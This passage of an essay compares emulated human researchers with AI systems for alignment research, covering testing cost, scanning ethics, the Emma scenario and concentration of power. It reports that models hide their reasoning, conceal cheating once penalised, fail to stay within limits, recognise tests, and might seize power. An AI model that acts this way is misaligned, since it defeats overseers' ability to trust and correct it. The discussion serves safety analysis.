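The cost of testing supports this. At Binder's prices, a thousand hours of interviews with an emulation running at five times human speed would cost $8 million, compared with at most about $32,000 for the same number of hours with a leading AI model. AI models have a less clear advantage in visibility, because operators could read the state of every simulated neuron just as they can read every number inside an AI model. In both cases, they would need to know how to interpret what they read. Researchers have had more practice with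 AI models, but they can't yet confidently infer a model's motives from its internal workings.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it, but it isn't always a true account of how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI's researchers found that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it.

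Events in 2026 are also mixed evidence for Binder's claim. OpenAI's internal tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits, so the company could shelve it before release. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still fail to contain it, or fail to learn how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

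| Kind of researcher | Main evidence for trusting it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | The original person's conduct over decades | The copy may be inaccurate, and the person never had such power |
| Learned imitation | Close agreement with a living person | The agreement may fail in new situations |
| AI system | Many cheap tests and inspection of its workings | The system may recognise the tests or hide its reasoning |

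A person's past conduct is valuable evidence of their character because it is hard to fake a good one for forty years in front of family and colleagues. AI models have no comparable history, so if scientists could show that copying was accurate, an emulated researcher might deserve more trust than an AI system that had passed every available test. But by Schons's optimistic date, AI researchers would have had about twenty more years to improve their methods of inspecting AI systems, and the emulation's advantage might have disappeared.

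### What a scan does to a person

Someone would have to let a scan destroy their living brain before anyone could test the resulting emulation. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Experiments on the emulation can't settle the philosophical question of whether the volunteer survives as the emulation, because the emulation would remember being the volunteer either way.

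*Killed by bad philosophy* describes an imaginary operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10 degrees Celsius, all communication between her neurons stops for an hour, and the surgeons then revive her. Most people would probably say that she survived, which suggests that a person can survive a complete pause in brain activity. The example is less helpful for judging whether someone would survive being scanned and emulated, because the surgical patient wakes up with the same brain. A project could also run two emulations from one scan, and it is hard to see how both could be the person who volunteered.

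The emulation could be a good researcher whether or not the volunteer survived as the emulation. But survival matters for consent, because agreeing to wake up in a computer is very different from agreeing to die and leave a copy behind. A project would have to tell volunteers that it didn't know which would happen.

Earlier stages of the work raise ethical problems too, and each stage of validation becomes harder to justify as it imitates a human brain more closely. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. He told Live Science that scientists should assume an emulated animal may be as conscious as the real one and spare it pain, perhaps with virtual painkillers. Greely, in *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, describes a similar dilemma with organoids and other living models of the brain. If scientists make these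 models "too good", they may deserve some of the protection that limits experiments on people.

The first human emulations might well have brain damage. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Sandberg as saying, "We don’t want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." He thinks the makers of these emulations would have a duty to look after them and might not be allowed to switch them off.

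### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, examine what it might take to make an emulation safe. In their story, governments ban more advanced AI after a series of catastrophes in the 2030s. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has combined the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into an emulation named Emma. She is incoherent at first, and after several million subjective years of adjustments her mind still resembles a dream or a psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the company tests her by making her believe that she has escaped and can copy herself or kill her enemies. If she chooses wrongly, the company erases her memory, changes her brain and tries again.

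Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It also makes her work without fair pay, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They add that OpenMind would have to show there were no further wrongs, including harms that humans can't experience or imagine.

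Many of these wrongs are ordinary safety measures. Salamon proposes restarting an emulation whenever the emulation's goals begin to shift, which would look to the emulation like erasing part of her life. Deceiving her may be the only way to learn what she would do with real power. Gathering the evidence the project needs to trust her therefore conflicts with the respect it owes her if she is a person.

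Emma may not be a person, and some theories hold that only living things can be conscious, but Bradley and Saad argue that this doubt doesn't remove the problem. They think it reasonable to give her at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They also think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. OpenMind's final round of tests takes about ten billion subjective years, so even a 1 per cent chance is equivalent, in expectation, to mistreating people for 100 million years.

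A research project could be far smaller. Twenty emulations each working for twenty subjective years would live through a total of 400 years. The expected figure would be four years at a probability of 1 per cent and 200 years at 50 per cent. This would still need a strong justification, but it is closer in scale to other dangerous work that society permits.

### Whether consent or necessity could justify it

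OpenMind might argue that Emma's life is good for her overall, or might give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: having helped a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Giving pleasure to a later version of Emma also doesn't benefit the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

The company could claim instead that a less scrupulous rival would do worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race that each used as its excuse. Preventing human extinction is a much better reason than winning a market, and Bradley and Saad don't claim that aligning an emulation can never be justified. But we have good historical reason to distrust people who want to harm a few outsiders for the greater good, and a project would have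 to show that safer or kinder methods wouldn't work.

Getting consent seems more feasible for a copied researcher than for Emma. OpenMind can't ask Emma's permission for the process that makes her able to consent, because she can't answer until it has happened. A biological researcher could agree before her scan to years of work, constant observation and occasional deception, as volunteers for some psychological experiments do. Her emulation would remember agreeing and would probably understand the reasons.

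That consent has limits, because the emulation might change her mind. If she can't withdraw, her earlier agreement begins to look like a contract to sell herself into slavery. If she can, the project needs to provide for her afterwards, and thirty years of retirement at human speed would cost more than $10 billion at Binder's prices. The operators would therefore be tempted to pause her and keep the file. Sandberg notes that an emulation restored from a backup suffers only a partial death, since she loses only the memories formed after the backup. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually deletes the backups.

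The emulation would also need a tolerable life. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* notes that an emulated brain would need a virtual body and environment, and that simple environments might be too boring. Boredom could be serious suffering for someone who has to live there for twenty years.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right, because a kind operator can leave and a company can be sold. Emulations would need legal rights and representatives who didn't work for their owner. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* holds that people must settle questions about moral status and responsibility before the technology matures.

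Automated alignment research may not avoid these problems. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced successors of today's AI models, which developers also confine, deceive and alter. The case for giving such systems moral consideration is less direct because they don't share the human brain's structure, but there could be far more of them. A halt would at least avoid creating new minds of either kind while people worked out how to treat them.

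### Who would hold the power

Every strategy for buying time gives somebody unusual power. At Binder's central estimate, a thousand emulated researchers would need about 20 million GPUs, so only a government or one of the largest companies could own such a team. The owner would choose whom to copy, could favour people loyal to it, and could restart anyone who objected. AI companies today depend on employees who can resign, report wrongdoing or sign open letters, but an emulation could do these things only if its owner allowed it.

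Her owner could also gain political power. Sandberg asks how governments should allocate votes if people can cheaply copy themselves, since anyone with enough computers could swing an election by making copies that vote. At first the price of chips would prevent this, but that protection would weaken as hardware improved.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation looks comparatively safe if people can protect their computing power from theft, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if attackers can easily steal it. Good security would stop criminals from running stolen copies of a researcher, but it would also make it harder for anyone else to resist a powerful owner.

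A laboratory with AI researchers could become powerful sooner, and with much less hardware, than one with emulated researchers. It too would depend less on human staff, and if its AI systems were misaligned, they might take that power for themselves. Embedded evaluators could warn the public that a company was preparing to abuse its position, if the company gave them enough access to notice. Amodei's proposal for companies to coordinate their pace would reduce the pressure to race, but established companies might use such agreements to keep out newcomers.

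The enforcers of a halt would have the power to inspect data centres, restrict research and attack another country's hardware. Belrose fears that this power could lead to permanent tyranny. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues divides it between the United States and China, each of which could block active decisions by the other. That would make it hard for one government to take over the system, though both might find it convenient to keep everyone else from developing AI. Enforcers could mainly prevent things, whereas a laboratory or an owner of emulations would also have a workforce that could design weapons, run companies and advise governments.

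An emulation project would probably need a halt, so it could combine the two kinds of power. The enforcers would have to let someone run fast human minds on thousands of chips while denying similar computing power to everyone else. Whoever owned that project would have no competitors. The United States and China could require both governments' approval before anyone ran an emulation, and could each choose some of the people to copy. Either government could then stop the work whenever it disliked the research's direction.
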